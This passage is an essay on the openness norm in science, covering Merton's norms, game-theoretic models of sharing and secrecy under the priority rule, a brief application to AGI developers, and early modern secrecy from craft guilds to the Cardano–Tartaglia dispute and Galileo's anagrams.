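# Openness norms in science and scientists' resistance to secrecy

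## The openness norm and the question of how deep it goes

Openness in science is the practice of disclosing findings, and the methods and data behind them, to anyone who wants to use or check them. Scientists commonly describe it as an obligation, and the openness norm is their shared expectation that colleagues will meet it. They also withhold a good deal, by refusing to share results, data, methods or code, by delaying, or by leaving things out. They hide unfinished work from rivals, sign confidentiality agreements with employers, and have at times kept back findings they thought dangerous. Scientists may value openness for its own sake and sometimes fail to practice it, or they may be open only while it suits them because funders and employers reward publication. Nuclear physicists, biologists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have all argued over when to publish, and the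 two explanations lead to different expectations about what they will do under pressure.

The conflict is old. In his 1722 treatise on converting wrought iron into steel, the French naturalist René-Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur answered people who found it strange that he had published secrets they thought he should have kept. He asked whether discoveries belong so completely to their discoverer that the public has no right to them. He wrote that researchers owe themselves first to their own country, but also to the rest of the world. Réaumur may well have believed in this principle, but publishing also earns an author a reputation, and we cannot tell from his reply which of these moved him.

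### Merton's four norms

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton quoted Réaumur's defence in a footnote to *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which is still the usual starting point for discussion of the subject. Merton wanted to describe the "ethos" of science, the values and norms that scientists regard as binding. He took the institutional goal of science to be extending certified knowledge and argued that four norms serve it.

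Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it, and to open careers to anyone competent. Disinterestedness means that science as an institution keeps a wide range of private motives in check, largely because experts inspect one another's work. Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even on matters that churches or states would rather protect from scrutiny. The remaining norm is "communism" (the quotation marks are Merton's), which holds that the findings of science belong to the scientific community. Later writers often call it communalism.

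Merton's argument for communism starts from the way scientists produce knowledge. Every discovery builds on the work of past and present colleagues, so the discoverer can claim recognition for it but not ownership. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs acquired any right to control its use. Because a community can hardly own findings it doesn't know about, Merton tied common ownership to a duty to communicate: "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm; full and open communication its enactment." He added that recognition depends on publication, which gives scientists a selfish reason to follow the norm. That reason can be strong under the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery public first.

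Merton considered the difficult case of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left much of his work unpublished. Cavendish had no ulterior motive for his silence, yet Merton observed that people respond to him with ambivalence. He quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley, who felt that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Those adjectives make sense only if other people had a claim on what Cavendish kept to himself. But this is weak evidence of a norm among scientists. Huxley was a layman, as Merton admitted, and he was writing more than a century after Cavendish died, too late for his disapproval to affect Cavendish.

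A patent holder discloses the invention, unlike Cavendish, who concealed his work. But patents violate common ownership, because the holder can stop others from using the invention or leave it unused. Merton called the communism of science incompatible with the treatment of technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 decision of the United States Supreme Court that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". He did not offer a resolution, but he reported several responses from scientists. Some took out patents defensively, to make sure that the public could use their work, some urged their colleagues to promote new businesses, and some advocated socialism. He also noticed that the medical profession frowned on doctors who patented their discoveries while many of its members opposed socialized medicine, so a profession can evidently accept common ownership of knowledge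 without accepting it for anything else.

### What a norm is, and what would count against one

For Merton, an institutional norm prescribes or forbids conduct. Members of the institution teach it by precept and example, punish departures from it, and internalize it "in varying degrees", so that it becomes part of a scientific conscience. He thought the norms of science bind scientists both because they help research and because scientists believe them "right and good". He also thought science was distinguished by the control its institutions exercise over ordinary motives, and that it was a mistake to look for motives peculiar to scientists. His account therefore doesn't require scientists to be unusually virtuous.

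Counting breaches therefore cannot show whether a norm exists. Merton's example came from the First World War. After ninety-three German scientists and scholars issued a manifesto in 1914, scientists on both sides accused the enemy's researchers of nationalist bias, dishonesty and incompetence. This plainly violated universalism, yet an accusation of nationalist bias is damaging only where people already accept that science should be free of it. Elsewhere, the same conduct is seen as patriotism. Likewise, a researcher who hides data and makes excuses is relying on the openness norm, as are the colleagues who complain about the secrecy.

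The claim that scientists hold a norm of openness risks being empty if no number of breaches could count against it. Merton's definition, which involves both sanction and conscience, provides a limit. If scientists withheld results openly, felt no need to excuse themselves and lost no standing for it, both sanction and conscience would be absent, and it would be hard to say what remained of the norm.

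From the 1970s, sociologists who entered laboratories found scientists guarding their ideas and keeping findings secret, as *Merton Redux* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts. Critics also proposed that scientists accept counter-norms, expectations opposite to Merton's. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* gives the counter-norm to communism, Merton's norm of sharing findings, as "solitariness", the expectation that findings stay secret at least until publication. *Merton Redux* defends Merton by treating his norms as a prescription for protecting science from authoritarian government. This answers the laboratory studies, but a prescription cannot tell us what scientists actually value. Merton also claimed to describe their values, writing that one could infer the ethos from scientists' customs, their many writings on the scientific spirit, and their indignation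 at violations. The writings and indignation are weak evidence of private conviction, because scientists also invoke norms to win arguments.

The norm's political setting is another reason for care. According to *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007), Merton first wrote about the ethos of science in 1938, in response to the Nazi government's treatment of German science. He listed five items: impersonality, intellectual honesty, integrity, disinterestedness and organized skepticism. He added communism in 1942, a year after favourably reviewing a book by the British scientist and socialist J. D. Bernal, who had written that "in its endeavour, science is communism". Enebakk places the young Merton close to Bernal and his circle. The sociologist Bernard Barber proposed the milder word "communality" in the 1950s, during Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists.

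Turner (2007), in *Merton's `Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context*, instead reads Merton as arguing against the Left. On Turner's account, Merton disputed the idea that science could be a model for society as a whole, and also the American Left's view that complex societies need regulation while science should be free of control. He answered that scientists already police themselves intensely, that their special ethos could clash with democratic demands, and that science therefore needs protection. Turner calls this a liberal argument in the language of the Left. On either account of his sympathies, Merton was making a political case, and a profession that wants to govern itself has good reason to proclaim high standards whether or not its members live by them.

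### A value, a rule and a habit

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "openness". The biomedical researchers in *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* equated it with sharing, freedom, communication and a communal norm, and many acknowledged that it was a "hot topic" or an "overhyped ideal". People tend to confuse three things the word can mean: a value that a person holds, a rule that other people enforce, and a habit that benefits those who practise it.

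The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Diagnosing Norms*, offers terms that keep them apart. A personal normative belief is someone's own view of what people ought to do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, and a person following a social norm conforms on condition that enough others conform and think that she should too. A custom is a pattern that people follow because it meets their needs, regardless of what anyone else does or thinks. Suppose that three scientists each deposit a dataset in a public archive, the first because she thinks it wrong to keep data back, the second because her colleagues would think badly of her otherwise, and the third because papers with public data win him more citations. An observer would see three identical deposits. (The third case fits Bicchieri's definition of a custom only loosely, since the citations come from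 other scientists.)

Asking the three for their opinions would be of limited help. Bicchieri notes that general attitudes correlate weakly with behaviour, and that "should" in a survey question can mean either that something is wrong or that it is unwise. She imagines two women who both answer that a wife should refrain from adultery. One believes that adulterers always get caught, and the other regards adultery as a breach of trust. If adultery became tolerated or impossible to detect, the first could easily change her mind, but the second would not. Openness can be tested in the same way, by changing the circumstances that make publication advantageous and seeing who still publishes.

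Where openness is enforced, a scientist who shares only because she fears her colleagues is acting from interest, but the colleagues who would punish her may be acting from conviction, or may merely want her data. Enforcement can also fail while private convictions stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarizes Bicchieri's view that people's behaviour matches their normative beliefs only when they prefer to conform if others do and also believe that others will. Scientists who all approve of sharing could therefore stop sharing once each suspected that the rest had stopped.

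### Two readings of openness

One view, which may be called the commitment reading, is that scientists value openness in itself. They publish partly because they believe knowledge belongs to everyone, and when they withhold it they feel they owe somebody an explanation. Many lapses are compatible with this reading, since people break promises they sincerely made. But if it is correct, scientists should remain open for at least a while after the rewards for openness have gone, even to their own disadvantage.

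On the interest reading, scientists are open because openness benefits them under present conditions. *For Money or Glory?* describes academic science as resting on "sometimes contradictory foundations of openness and secrecy", with a reward system based on priority and recognition that encourages scientists to share what they find. Scientists in such a system can sincerely believe in openness, because people readily come to believe in rules that have served them well. The interest reading predicts only that when the rewards change, scientists' conduct will change too, and that their beliefs may well change later.

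Merton remarked, in discussing disinterestedness, that the dictates of sentiment and of expediency "largely coincide", and he thought this was good for the stability of the institution. The overlap also makes it very hard to tell, in ordinary academic life, which of the two motivates scientists to be open.

The values themselves may also change. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* attributes changes in the norms of sharing data and materials to private companies' funding of science and the conditions they attach to it. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, reports the historian Lorraine Daston's view that the moral economies on which science depends are created, modified and destroyed over time. A commitment could then be real in one generation and gone in the next, so evidence about a single career may not show whether the commitment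 lasts over a century.

### Where the readings diverge

The two readings come apart when circumstances separate what scientists value from what pays them. Three such changes recur in the history of science.

| What changes | Prediction if scientists value openness | Prediction if openness merely pays |
|---|---|---|
| A company replaces a public funder | Researchers bargain for the right to publish, and some refuse money that comes without it | Disclosure shrinks to whatever the new funder rewards, with little protest |
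| The employer forbids publication | Researchers demand higher pay to accept the ban, seek exemptions, or leave | Researchers comply once the salary makes up for the lost credit and career prospects |
| The result looks dangerous | Researchers publish, or withhold only what the danger requires and explain why | Researchers publish when credit outweighs blame, and withhold when secrecy also suits them |

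In each case, the most informative thing to look for is what a scientist gave up for openness. Praising openness is easy, but a scientist who turns down a grant or a better-paid job in order to publish has shown how much she values it. The sacrifice has to be real, though, and a young researcher who accepts a lower salary for the freedom to publish may be building a reputation that will earn the money back later. A scientist who sacrifices nothing may still care about openness, since someone with debts may sign a confidentiality agreement she dislikes. The question of depth is therefore how much pressure it takes before scientists give up openness.

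Selection bias is the main problem in studying the effect of funding. If scientists on company money publish less than scientists on public grants, it may be because those who cared least about publishing took company money in the first place. A fair test would follow the same scientists before and after their funding changes.

When a contract or secrecy law binds scientists to an employer's ban, their compliance shows little about what they value. Their conduct in borderline cases reveals more, as does their conduct after the ban ends, when late publication may bring little credit. *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, a study of synthetic biologists in Australia, reports that university commercialization offices worry that scientists will reveal work that could support a patent, and that some scientists bypass the office and decide for themselves what to put in the public domain.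 These scientists may have acted out of commitment to openness, but they may also have been protecting their careers, which require publication. Others engaged in what the study calls "sharing by not sharing", keeping up the appearance of openness to save face and satisfy publication requirements. This second group does not seem to value openness, although a rule requiring it is plainly being enforced on them.

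Danger is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a scientist who refuses to publish may be acting on a second duty rather than a weak commitment to openness. Codes of research conduct already contain such conflicts. *Value pluralism in research integrity* compares the Australian code, which requires researchers to share methods and findings openly, with Brazilian directives that require team members to keep data and partial results confidential until publication. A doctor who conceals a patient's name from readers has not abandoned openness, and a biologist who conceals a method for making a pathogen more transmissible may be in the same position. Nor does publishing a dangerous result prove a commitment to openness, since an alarming result can make its author famous. A scientist who withholds one may give up credit that a rival will later collect.

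A competing duty differs from a convenient excuse mostly in how the scientist withholds information. *Working with Research Integrity*, guidance for research organisations, asks for explicit justification of confidentiality in publicly funded work and offers the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". We would expect a scientist who still values openness to roughly follow that rule. She would hold back the hazardous detail and release the rest, give reasons that others can examine, and apply the same standard whether or not publication would bring her credit. If she cites danger only where secrecy also protects a patent or a lead over competitors, self-interest explains her conduct just as well, even if the danger is real.

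## How competition for credit makes scientists both publish and conceal

Publishing brings a scientist credit, but the wish for credit can also make her secretive. A chemist who has solved the first half of a problem would like recognition now, but her paper would help other laboratories solve the second half before she does. If one of them published the full solution first, she would be "scooped". The interest reading explains openness largely by the rewards of credit, so it depends on how often those rewards favour publishing over hiding.

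### Recognition as the only property

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, his 1957 presidential address to the American Sociological Society, Merton asked why scientists have quarrelled for centuries over who discovered what first (Newton's dispute with Leibniz over the calculus is the best-known case). He thought the people involved were reacting to what they saw as the breach of a moral rule. Vanity alone could not explain the quarrels, he argued, because modest people took part in them, and so did friends and bystanders who had nothing to gain.

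Merton argued that scientists can claim recognition for their discoveries but not ownership of them, and he thought they defend their claim to recognition so fiercely because they have no other. Publishing a finding gives it away but also establishes the author's only claim to it, a point Merton repeated in a 1977 memoir that Today in Science History excerpts.

Merton saw the wish for recognition as more than greed. A scientist's job is to produce new knowledge, and recognition from competent colleagues is the best evidence she can have that she has done so. A scientist who wants credit may therefore partly want to know that she has done her job well, which makes the two readings of openness harder to separate.

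Scientists are also supposed to be humble, acknowledging their debt to predecessors and admitting how little they know. Merton argued that this norm conflicts with the demand for originality, most painfully when two people reach the same result. A discoverer who values originality wants to claim the result as hers, but doing so looks petty.

Charles Darwin felt both pressures. He had worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it when, in June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same theory. Darwin confessed to his friend Joseph Hooker that he had wrongly imagined he had a "grand enough soul not to care" if someone beat him to it. He also worried that rushing into print would look dishonourable. His friends solved the problem by presenting work by both men at the same meeting. Darwin was unusually candid about this conflict. Most scientists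 who feel it have a reason to play down their interest in priority, so they probably understate how much the desire for credit motivates them to publish.

### Why the priority rule rewards disclosure

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), explained why it might be sensible to reward only the first discoverer. Funders cannot easily observe how hard or how well scientists work, so they do better to reward results, and they have little reason to pay for the same result twice. A secret result earns no reward because colleagues cannot check it or confirm who found it first. This priority rule therefore encourages scientists to work quickly and disclose what they find, with hardly any supervision. Rewarding only the winner would make science a frighteningly insecure way to earn a living, but universities reduce the risk by paying a regular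 salary, partly for teaching.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens considered how the rule affects scientists' choice of projects. He argued that it allocates resources especially efficiently where a second success adds little to the first, which he thought typical of scientific inquiry. This is somewhat too strong, since independent confirmation makes a finding more certain. But scientists can deliberately confirm a published finding, whereas two laboratories that unknowingly repeat each other's work did not choose to spend their effort that way.

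Dasgupta and David also distinguished science from technology by how each community treats disclosure, rather than by method or subject. On this view, a physicist who moves from a university to a company may leave science for technology while doing the same experiments, because her new employer profits from knowledge that competitors lack. This fits the interest reading well, since her values don't have to change.

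Dasgupta and David recognized a drawback of the priority rule. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), the philosopher Remco Heesen quotes their warning that full disclosure is in tension with "the individualistic competitive urge to win priority races". A scientist has to publish to win, but publishing too early may help someone else win the next race.

### A two-step race

A small example, based on the model Heesen analyses, shows how this tension can be resolved either way. Two scientists, A and B, are working on the same project, which has two steps that must be completed in order. The first to publish step 1 earns c1 units of credit, and the first to publish step 2 earns c2. Both work at the same constant rate, so each has the same chance of finishing a step in the coming week, however long they have already spent on it. At any moment, then, each is equally likely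 to be the next to finish a step. A has just solved step 1, and B has not.

If A publishes step 1, she earns its credit, c1, at once. B reads her paper, they begin step 2 together, and A has an even chance of finishing first and earning c2. Her expected credit is c1 + c2/2.

If A hides her result, she can begin step 2 while B is still working on step 1. Half the time she finishes before B does, publishes both steps and collects c1 + c2. The other half of the time B solves step 1 first, and A's prospects then depend on what B does with it:

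- If B also hides, they race for step 2 with all the credit at stake, and A wins half of these races. Her overall expectation is (c1 + c2)/2 + (c1 + c2)/4, which is 3(c1 + c2)/4.
- If B publishes, B takes c1, and A has an even chance of winning c2. Her overall expectation is (c1 + c2)/2 + c2/4, which is c1/2 + 3c2/4.

Comparing these amounts with c1 + c2/2 shows when A should publish. If B would hide, c1 must be greater than c2. If B would publish, c1 need only be greater than c2/2.

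| What A expects to earn | c1 = 3, c2 = 2 | c1 = 1, c2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes step 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A hides it, and B would hide too | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| A hides it, and B would publish | 3 | 3.5 |

When the first step is worth 3 units of credit and the second 2, A does best to publish, whatever she expects B to do. When the first is worth 1 and the second 4, she does best to hide. She wants credit in both cases, and only how her field distributes it has changed.

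Between the two thresholds, A's best choice depends on whether she expects B to be secretive. With c1 = 3 and c2 = 4, she expects 5 if she publishes, 5.25 if she hides and B is secretive, and 4.5 if she hides and B is open. Mutual suspicion should still not keep such a field secretive, because B would do better to publish step 1 if he knew that A already had it. By publishing he would collect c1 and keep an even chance of c2, while by hiding he would have only an even chance of both. If A expects B to see this, she should expect him to publish and do the same.

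Secrecy need not reduce the credit that competitors receive on average. Each of two scientists can expect half of the total whether both publish or both hide their work. But secrecy delays the result for everyone waiting for it. If each step of a two-step project takes one person a year on average, two scientists who publish will finish in an average of a year, while two who hide their work will take fifteen months, because one often has to repeat a step that the other has already solved.

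### Whether credit is enough

Heesen's model, which he calls the Intermediate Results Game, allows any number of scientists and steps, and lets some scientists work faster than others. He follows Merton in assuming that a scientist who comes second gets no credit, however close the finish. (In practice, scooped scientists do get some credit, according to economists who have measured their losses.) His main condition, "Proportional Credit", is that for each scientist, the credit for a step multiplied by her speed at completing it must never be higher for a later step than for an earlier one, so that later steps don't earn her more credit for the time they take. With equal and constant speeds, as in the example above, c1 must be at least as large as c2. Heesen also reports a weaker condition from Banerjee and colleagues (2014), which in the same example requires c1 to be at least half of c2.

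Heesen proves that, under Proportional Credit, scientists who maximize their expected credit will all publish every step as soon as they complete it. In any other pattern of behaviour, at least one of them could earn more by acting differently. This holds whether or not they can tell how far their rivals have progressed. Heesen also considers scientists who, instead of calculating their best strategy, mostly repeat what they did last time, occasionally try the alternative, and stick with it if it earned them more. If they experiment rarely enough, they eventually share their results nearly all the time.

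In one of his examples, a scientist works three times as fast as her only rival on a project with two steps worth 16 units each. If both publish, she expects 24 units and the rival 8. If both hide, she expects 27 and the rival 5, so she would gain from general secrecy. But whatever she does, the rival does better by publishing, and once he publishes, she expects 24 units from publishing and 23.25 from hiding. She therefore publishes too, but she gains only about three per cent by doing so. A modest extra reward for secrecy, such as the prospect of a patent, could easily reverse her choice.

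Heesen's other example violates Proportional Credit. The two scientists are equally fast, but the second step takes a third as long as the first and earns the same credit. Each therefore does better to hide the first step, whatever the other does. Heesen accepts that such cases may be common, because science tends to reward social value more than difficulty, and whoever puts everything together may get a large share of the credit. The laser is an example of the risk of sharing early results. The American physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind it before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build the first partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

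Strevens is less confident that credit can get scientists to share. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), he argued that the priority rule gives scientists strong reason to publish after a discovery, but also reason to conceal their data, techniques and early hypotheses before it, when sharing would help others most. His solution resembles the social contract of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which self-interested people accept a common rule because each does better when everyone is bound by it. He claims that scientists would be willing to sign a contract requiring them to share, and that the openness norm serves as such a contract.

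*Openness norms in AGI development*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains Strevens's model in detail. In the model, each research programme has a probability of eventually making the discovery and a "race-clinching probability", the chance that it gets there first if its rival would eventually have succeeded too. Strevens considers several ways that sharing information might help, such as moving every programme forward by the same amount of time or speeding them all up by the same factor. In these cases, each programme becomes more likely to succeed, but its chance of winning a race against a successful rival stays the same.

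A hypothetical example shows why this calls for a contract. Suppose that two laboratories each have a 50 per cent chance of ever solving a problem, independently of each other, and that if both would solve it, each is equally likely to finish first. Each then has a 37.5 per cent chance of getting the credit. If exchanging data raises each laboratory's chance of solving the problem to 70 per cent, its chance of credit rises to 45.5 per cent, and the chance that nobody solves the problem falls from 25 to 9 per cent. If only one laboratory shares its data, the other's chance of solving the problem rises to 70 per cent and its chance of credit to 52.5 per cent, while the chance of credit for the laboratory that shared falls to 32.5 per cent. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by withholding, whatever the other side does, although both would do better if both shared than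 if both withheld.

The model works less well when one side gains more from the exchange. A leading laboratory may give its closest competitor exactly what the competitor lacks and receive little in return. That would lower the leader's chance of winning the race, so it might reasonably refuse to sign. Strevens argues for sharing everything, rather than a carefully balanced amount, partly because complicated contracts are hard to run when the parties must first agree on what counts as an equal amount of information. That is a fair point, but it gives the leader no reason to accept a simple contract that makes it worse off. *Openness norms in AGI development* adds that people who run successful groups probably tend to believe they are ahead, which would make them reluctant to sign even if they were mistaken.

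### The assumptions that divide Heesen and Strevens

Heesen and Strevens both assume that scientists want credit, and they disagree mainly about what can earn it. In Heesen's model, a scientist can publish each step separately and earn credit for it, which rewards early sharing. Strevens considers the period before there is anything to publish. If only the final discovery earns credit, then c1 is zero in the two-step example, and A should hide step 1.

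Heesen and Strevens also make different assumptions about failure. In Heesen's game somebody always completes the project, so the total credit is fixed and one scientist's gain is another's loss. Strevens allows that nobody may succeed. Sharing then makes success more likely and increases the total credit scientists can expect, which gives them a common interest in a contract. Heesen concedes that Strevens's assumption is arguably more realistic. He leaves open whether his own result would hold in a model with both possible failure and credit for partial results.

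Strevens and Heesen also disagree about how much the openness norm requires. Strevens objects that, on Heesen's account, raw data and details of method would stay hidden, since they rarely make a paper by themselves. Heesen replies that scientists' compliance drops steeply for material too slight or too detailed to publish, so Strevens may be explaining a norm that doesn't exist. But low compliance doesn't show that the norm is absent, because a norm can survive frequent breaches as long as colleagues still resent them. Heesen suggests that institutions should give credit for data and details of method if they want scientists to share them, which is sensible whoever is right about the norm.

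In Bicchieri's terms, Strevens treats openness as a social norm, which people follow partly because others expect them to. Heesen thinks the priority rule can make sharing worthwhile even when nobody expects it. A later commentary that Heesen co-wrote describes the dispute as one over whether the ethical side of the norm has to come before the individual incentive. Heesen does not deny that scientists disapprove of secrecy, but he suggests that the disapproval comes from the wider scientific community, which has to wait longer for results, or that people have come to value an entrenched practice.

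Heesen proposes a test based on who complains most when a scientist withholds a result. If openness is a contract among competitors, it should be her direct rivals, because she has treated them unfairly. If credit sustains openness, her rivals gain on average from her mistake, and the loudest complaints should come from people working on neighbouring problems. The test could mislead, though, because scientists may not know what is in their interest. A rival who has spent a year repeating a hidden result would probably resent the secrecy, even if it improved his chances of credit.

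The two accounts are compatible if they explain different kinds of sharing. Credit plausibly explains why scientists publish finished work, but it explains less well why they would send unpublished data to a competitor. That second kind of sharing seems to require something like a contract or a personal conviction.

*Openness norms in AGI development* applies both models to the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its author expects Proportional Credit to fail there because most of the profit would go to whoever completes the final stages, and concludes that developers will not share by default. The author is more hopeful about a contract limited to safety research, which developers could exchange without much effect on who wins, but acknowledges that they would have a reason to break it whenever a safety technique also made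 a competitor's system more capable.

### How open science can collapse

A scientist's reward for publishing also depends on later researchers. *Disclosure or secrecy?* (Mukherjee and Stern, 2009) examines this dependence with an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation of researchers works with whatever knowledge the previous one disclosed. A researcher who keeps a finding secret gets a private return whatever later researchers do, while one who discloses it benefits partly from their use of it, which is not guaranteed.

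A simplified version with invented numbers shows how doubts about future citation can lead researchers to secrecy. Suppose that secrecy is worth 6 to each researcher, and that disclosure is worth 10 if the next generation uses and cites the work and nothing if it does not. Disclosure is then the better choice only for a researcher who thinks the chance of this is above 60 per cent. Researchers who put the chance at 70 per cent will disclose, but if their estimate falls to 50 per cent, they will keep their findings secret, even though the values of secrecy and citation have not changed. Their pessimism may also be self-fulfilling, because the next generation will have less published work to build on, and researchers who work in secret publish no papers in which to cite anyone.

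Mukherjee and Stern found that, under some conditions, either open science or secrecy can sustain itself. Open science brings greater social welfare under those conditions, but a community could still be stuck with secrecy. They think public support for research training, the design of intellectual property, and scientific norms and institutions such as effective peer review can help keep science open over the long run.

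Norms therefore have a role in an account otherwise based on self-interest. Scientists who believe in openness may keep publishing when others begin to doubt that it benefits them, and this could be enough to restore confidence.

Disclosure is also usually partial. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antic and Pei, 2026) presents a general model, not specific to science, in which each person benefits when his successor acts more boldly, and good news makes successors bolder. As messages become more certain to reach the next generation, people become more selective about what they pass on, and in the limit they conceal everything except the most favourable evidence. If scientists have similar interests, better archives would not be enough to make them report disappointing results.

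### What the models cannot show about motives

Heesen's argument needs real scientists to be only somewhat sensitive to credit; he does not claim that they rationally maximize it. His theorems establish that credit could sustain sharing even if scientists had no belief in openness, but not that it does so in practice, because a scientist who believes in openness will behave the same way wherever publishing also earns credit.

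In the two-step example with c1 = 1 and c2 = 4, A loses between 0.5 and 0.75 units of expected credit by publishing. If she understands this and publishes anyway, she must want something besides expected credit, possibly to honor a commitment to openness. Scientists who publish early in fields that reserve most of the credit for the final result are therefore better evidence for the commitment reading than scientists who publish in fields that spread credit across the steps.

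Even there, she may publish only because she dislikes risk. Publishing guarantees A 1 unit and gives her an even chance of 4 more, while hiding leaves her with nothing one time in four. A young researcher whose contract is about to expire might well prefer the safer course, and we could not infer her views on common ownership from that choice. Outsiders also have to estimate c1 and c2, because no published figures exist for any field, so they may think she is making a sacrifice when she isn't.

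Differences between fields are just as hard to interpret. Jiang, Thursby and Thursby (2012), in *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition*, modelled a researcher who must decide whether to disclose a partial solution or keep it secret until the project is finished. They designed the model after interviewing scientists in fields that included molecular biology, computer science and mathematics, whose disclosure habits differ widely. The more open fields could attract people who care more about openness, or the same people could behave differently in different fields because the competition differs, as A does when c1 and c2 change.

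Scientists' stated reasons for disclosing results provide information that the models lack, although Merton's remarks on humility suggest not taking those reasons at face value. In *Prepublication Disclosure Of Scientific Results*, Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018) surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of the fields, a majority disclosed results before publication, and their reasons varied significantly. A model that assigns every scientist the same motive may still correctly predict how many will disclose, but it cannot predict which of them would continue if they no longer received credit.

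## How early modern scholars moved from keeping secrets to publishing

Scientists today claim a discovery by publishing it. In medieval and Renaissance Europe, people who investigated nature had good reasons to keep their findings secret, and publishing became a norm only from the late sixteenth century. If they changed because somebody began to reward openness, history would give some support to the view that scientists favor openness out of self-interest.

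### Craft mysteries and books of secrets

*From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) describes a medieval world in which nearly everything discouraged disclosure. Learned writers wanted to keep the "vulgar multitude" from knowledge that gave power over material things. Merchants hid trade routes, and craftsmen hid recipes, sometimes because their guild required it. Alchemists were still guarding their procedures in the eighteenth century. Some writers feared that disclosure would cause real harm. According to *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, an essay from the British Society for the History of Mathematics, the thirteenth-century scholar Roger Bacon hid a recipe for gunpowder in an anagram that he expected educated readers to solve.

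The historian Pamela Long argued that craft secrets became a distinct category only in the late Middle Ages, when urban guilds began to claim ownership of techniques, as Vermeir and Margócsy report in *States of Secrecy* (2012). Guild masters taught their techniques to apprentices, so a secret could outlive its inventor. From the fourteenth century, rulers tried to acquire craft knowledge from abroad by granting patents to foreign craftsmen, many of whom received a local monopoly in return for bringing their techniques and training local workers.

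Printers then found that secrets sold well. "Books of secrets", studied by the historian William Eamon, were collections of medical, household and craft recipes, and they were among the most popular printed works of their time. One of the best known appeared in Venice in 1555 under the name Alessio Piemontese, probably a pseudonym of the writer Girolamo Ruscelli. In the preface, Alessio confesses that he once refused to give a remedy to a surgeon, whose patient then died, and that remorse made him publish his secrets. The story may have been invented to sell the book, but it would hardly have helped sales unless readers thought it was wrong to hoard a cure. This suggests that some disapproval of secrecy existed a century before the Royal Society was founded.

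### The quarrel over the cubic equation

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy had a particular reason to keep their methods secret. They competed for pupils and teaching posts partly through public contests, in which each man set problems for the other, so a method that nobody else knew gave its owner an advantage.

In the early sixteenth century, Scipione del Ferro, who taught at the University of Bologna, learned how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive. The method is to find two numbers, u and v, such that u − v = q and uv = (p/3)³, which requires solving only a quadratic equation. Then x is the cube root of u minus the cube root of v. For x³ + 6x = 20, u is √108 + 10, v is √108 − 10, and x is 2. Anyone can check that 2 is correct, because 2³ + 6 × 2 = 20, but it is hard to work out the method from the answer.

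Del Ferro told only a few people his method before he died in 1526. One of them, his pupil Antonio Maria Fior, used it in 1535 to challenge Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice. Each man set the other thirty problems, and all of Fior's depended on del Ferro's type of equation. Tartaglia found the method himself shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty within hours. Fior did badly on Tartaglia's more varied problems.

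Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, wanted to include the rule in a book. Tartaglia refused, saying he would publish it himself. Cardano then offered to introduce him to the governor of Milan, a valuable patron for a man who had written on artillery. Tartaglia went to Milan in March 1539. By his account, Cardano swore on the Gospels never to publish the rule and promised to write it down only in cipher, so that nobody could understand it after his death. Tartaglia then gave it to him as a poem.

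Cardano's assistant, Lodovico Ferrari, later solved equations containing x⁴. His method required solving a cubic equation, so Cardano's promise kept Ferrari's discovery out of print as well. In 1543 the two men visited Bologna, where del Ferro's son-in-law showed them that del Ferro had found the rule first. Cardano decided he was now free to publish. His *Ars Magna* (1545) contained both solutions and credited del Ferro and Tartaglia with the cubic.

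Tartaglia was furious, and in 1546 he printed his version of the affair, including the oath. Ferrari, who claimed to have been present in 1539, denied that Cardano had sworn any oath. He and Tartaglia exchanged printed insults and challenges until they met for a public debate in Milan in August 1548. Tartaglia left before it ended, and Ferrari claimed victory.

Mathematicians still call the rule Cardano's formula. Cardano had acknowledged Tartaglia's work, so Tartaglia mainly complained that Cardano had broken a promise to him and spoiled his plan to publish. Tartaglia evidently expected readers to sympathize with him even though he had kept an important result to himself for ten years. Under Merton's norm, he would have had to explain the delay.

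### Claiming a discovery without revealing it

Anagrams let scholars claim a discovery while concealing it. A scholar summarized his finding in a sentence, scrambled the letters and sent them to people who could later confirm when they had received them. If a rival announced the same finding, the scholar could unscramble the letters to show that he had known it earlier.

In the summer of 1610, Galileo's telescope seemed to show that Saturn consisted of three bodies. He circulated the finding as an anagram in August and revealed the solution in November. In the meantime, the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a Latin line about two moons of Mars, which he had already guessed might exist. Biagioli (2012) tells this story in *From ciphers to confidentiality* and points out another weakness of anagrams. In December, Galileo sent a second one, about the phases of Venus, and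 solved it on 1 January 1611. If a rival had announced the phases before Galileo finished observing them, Galileo could have used the anagram to claim a discovery he had not yet completed.

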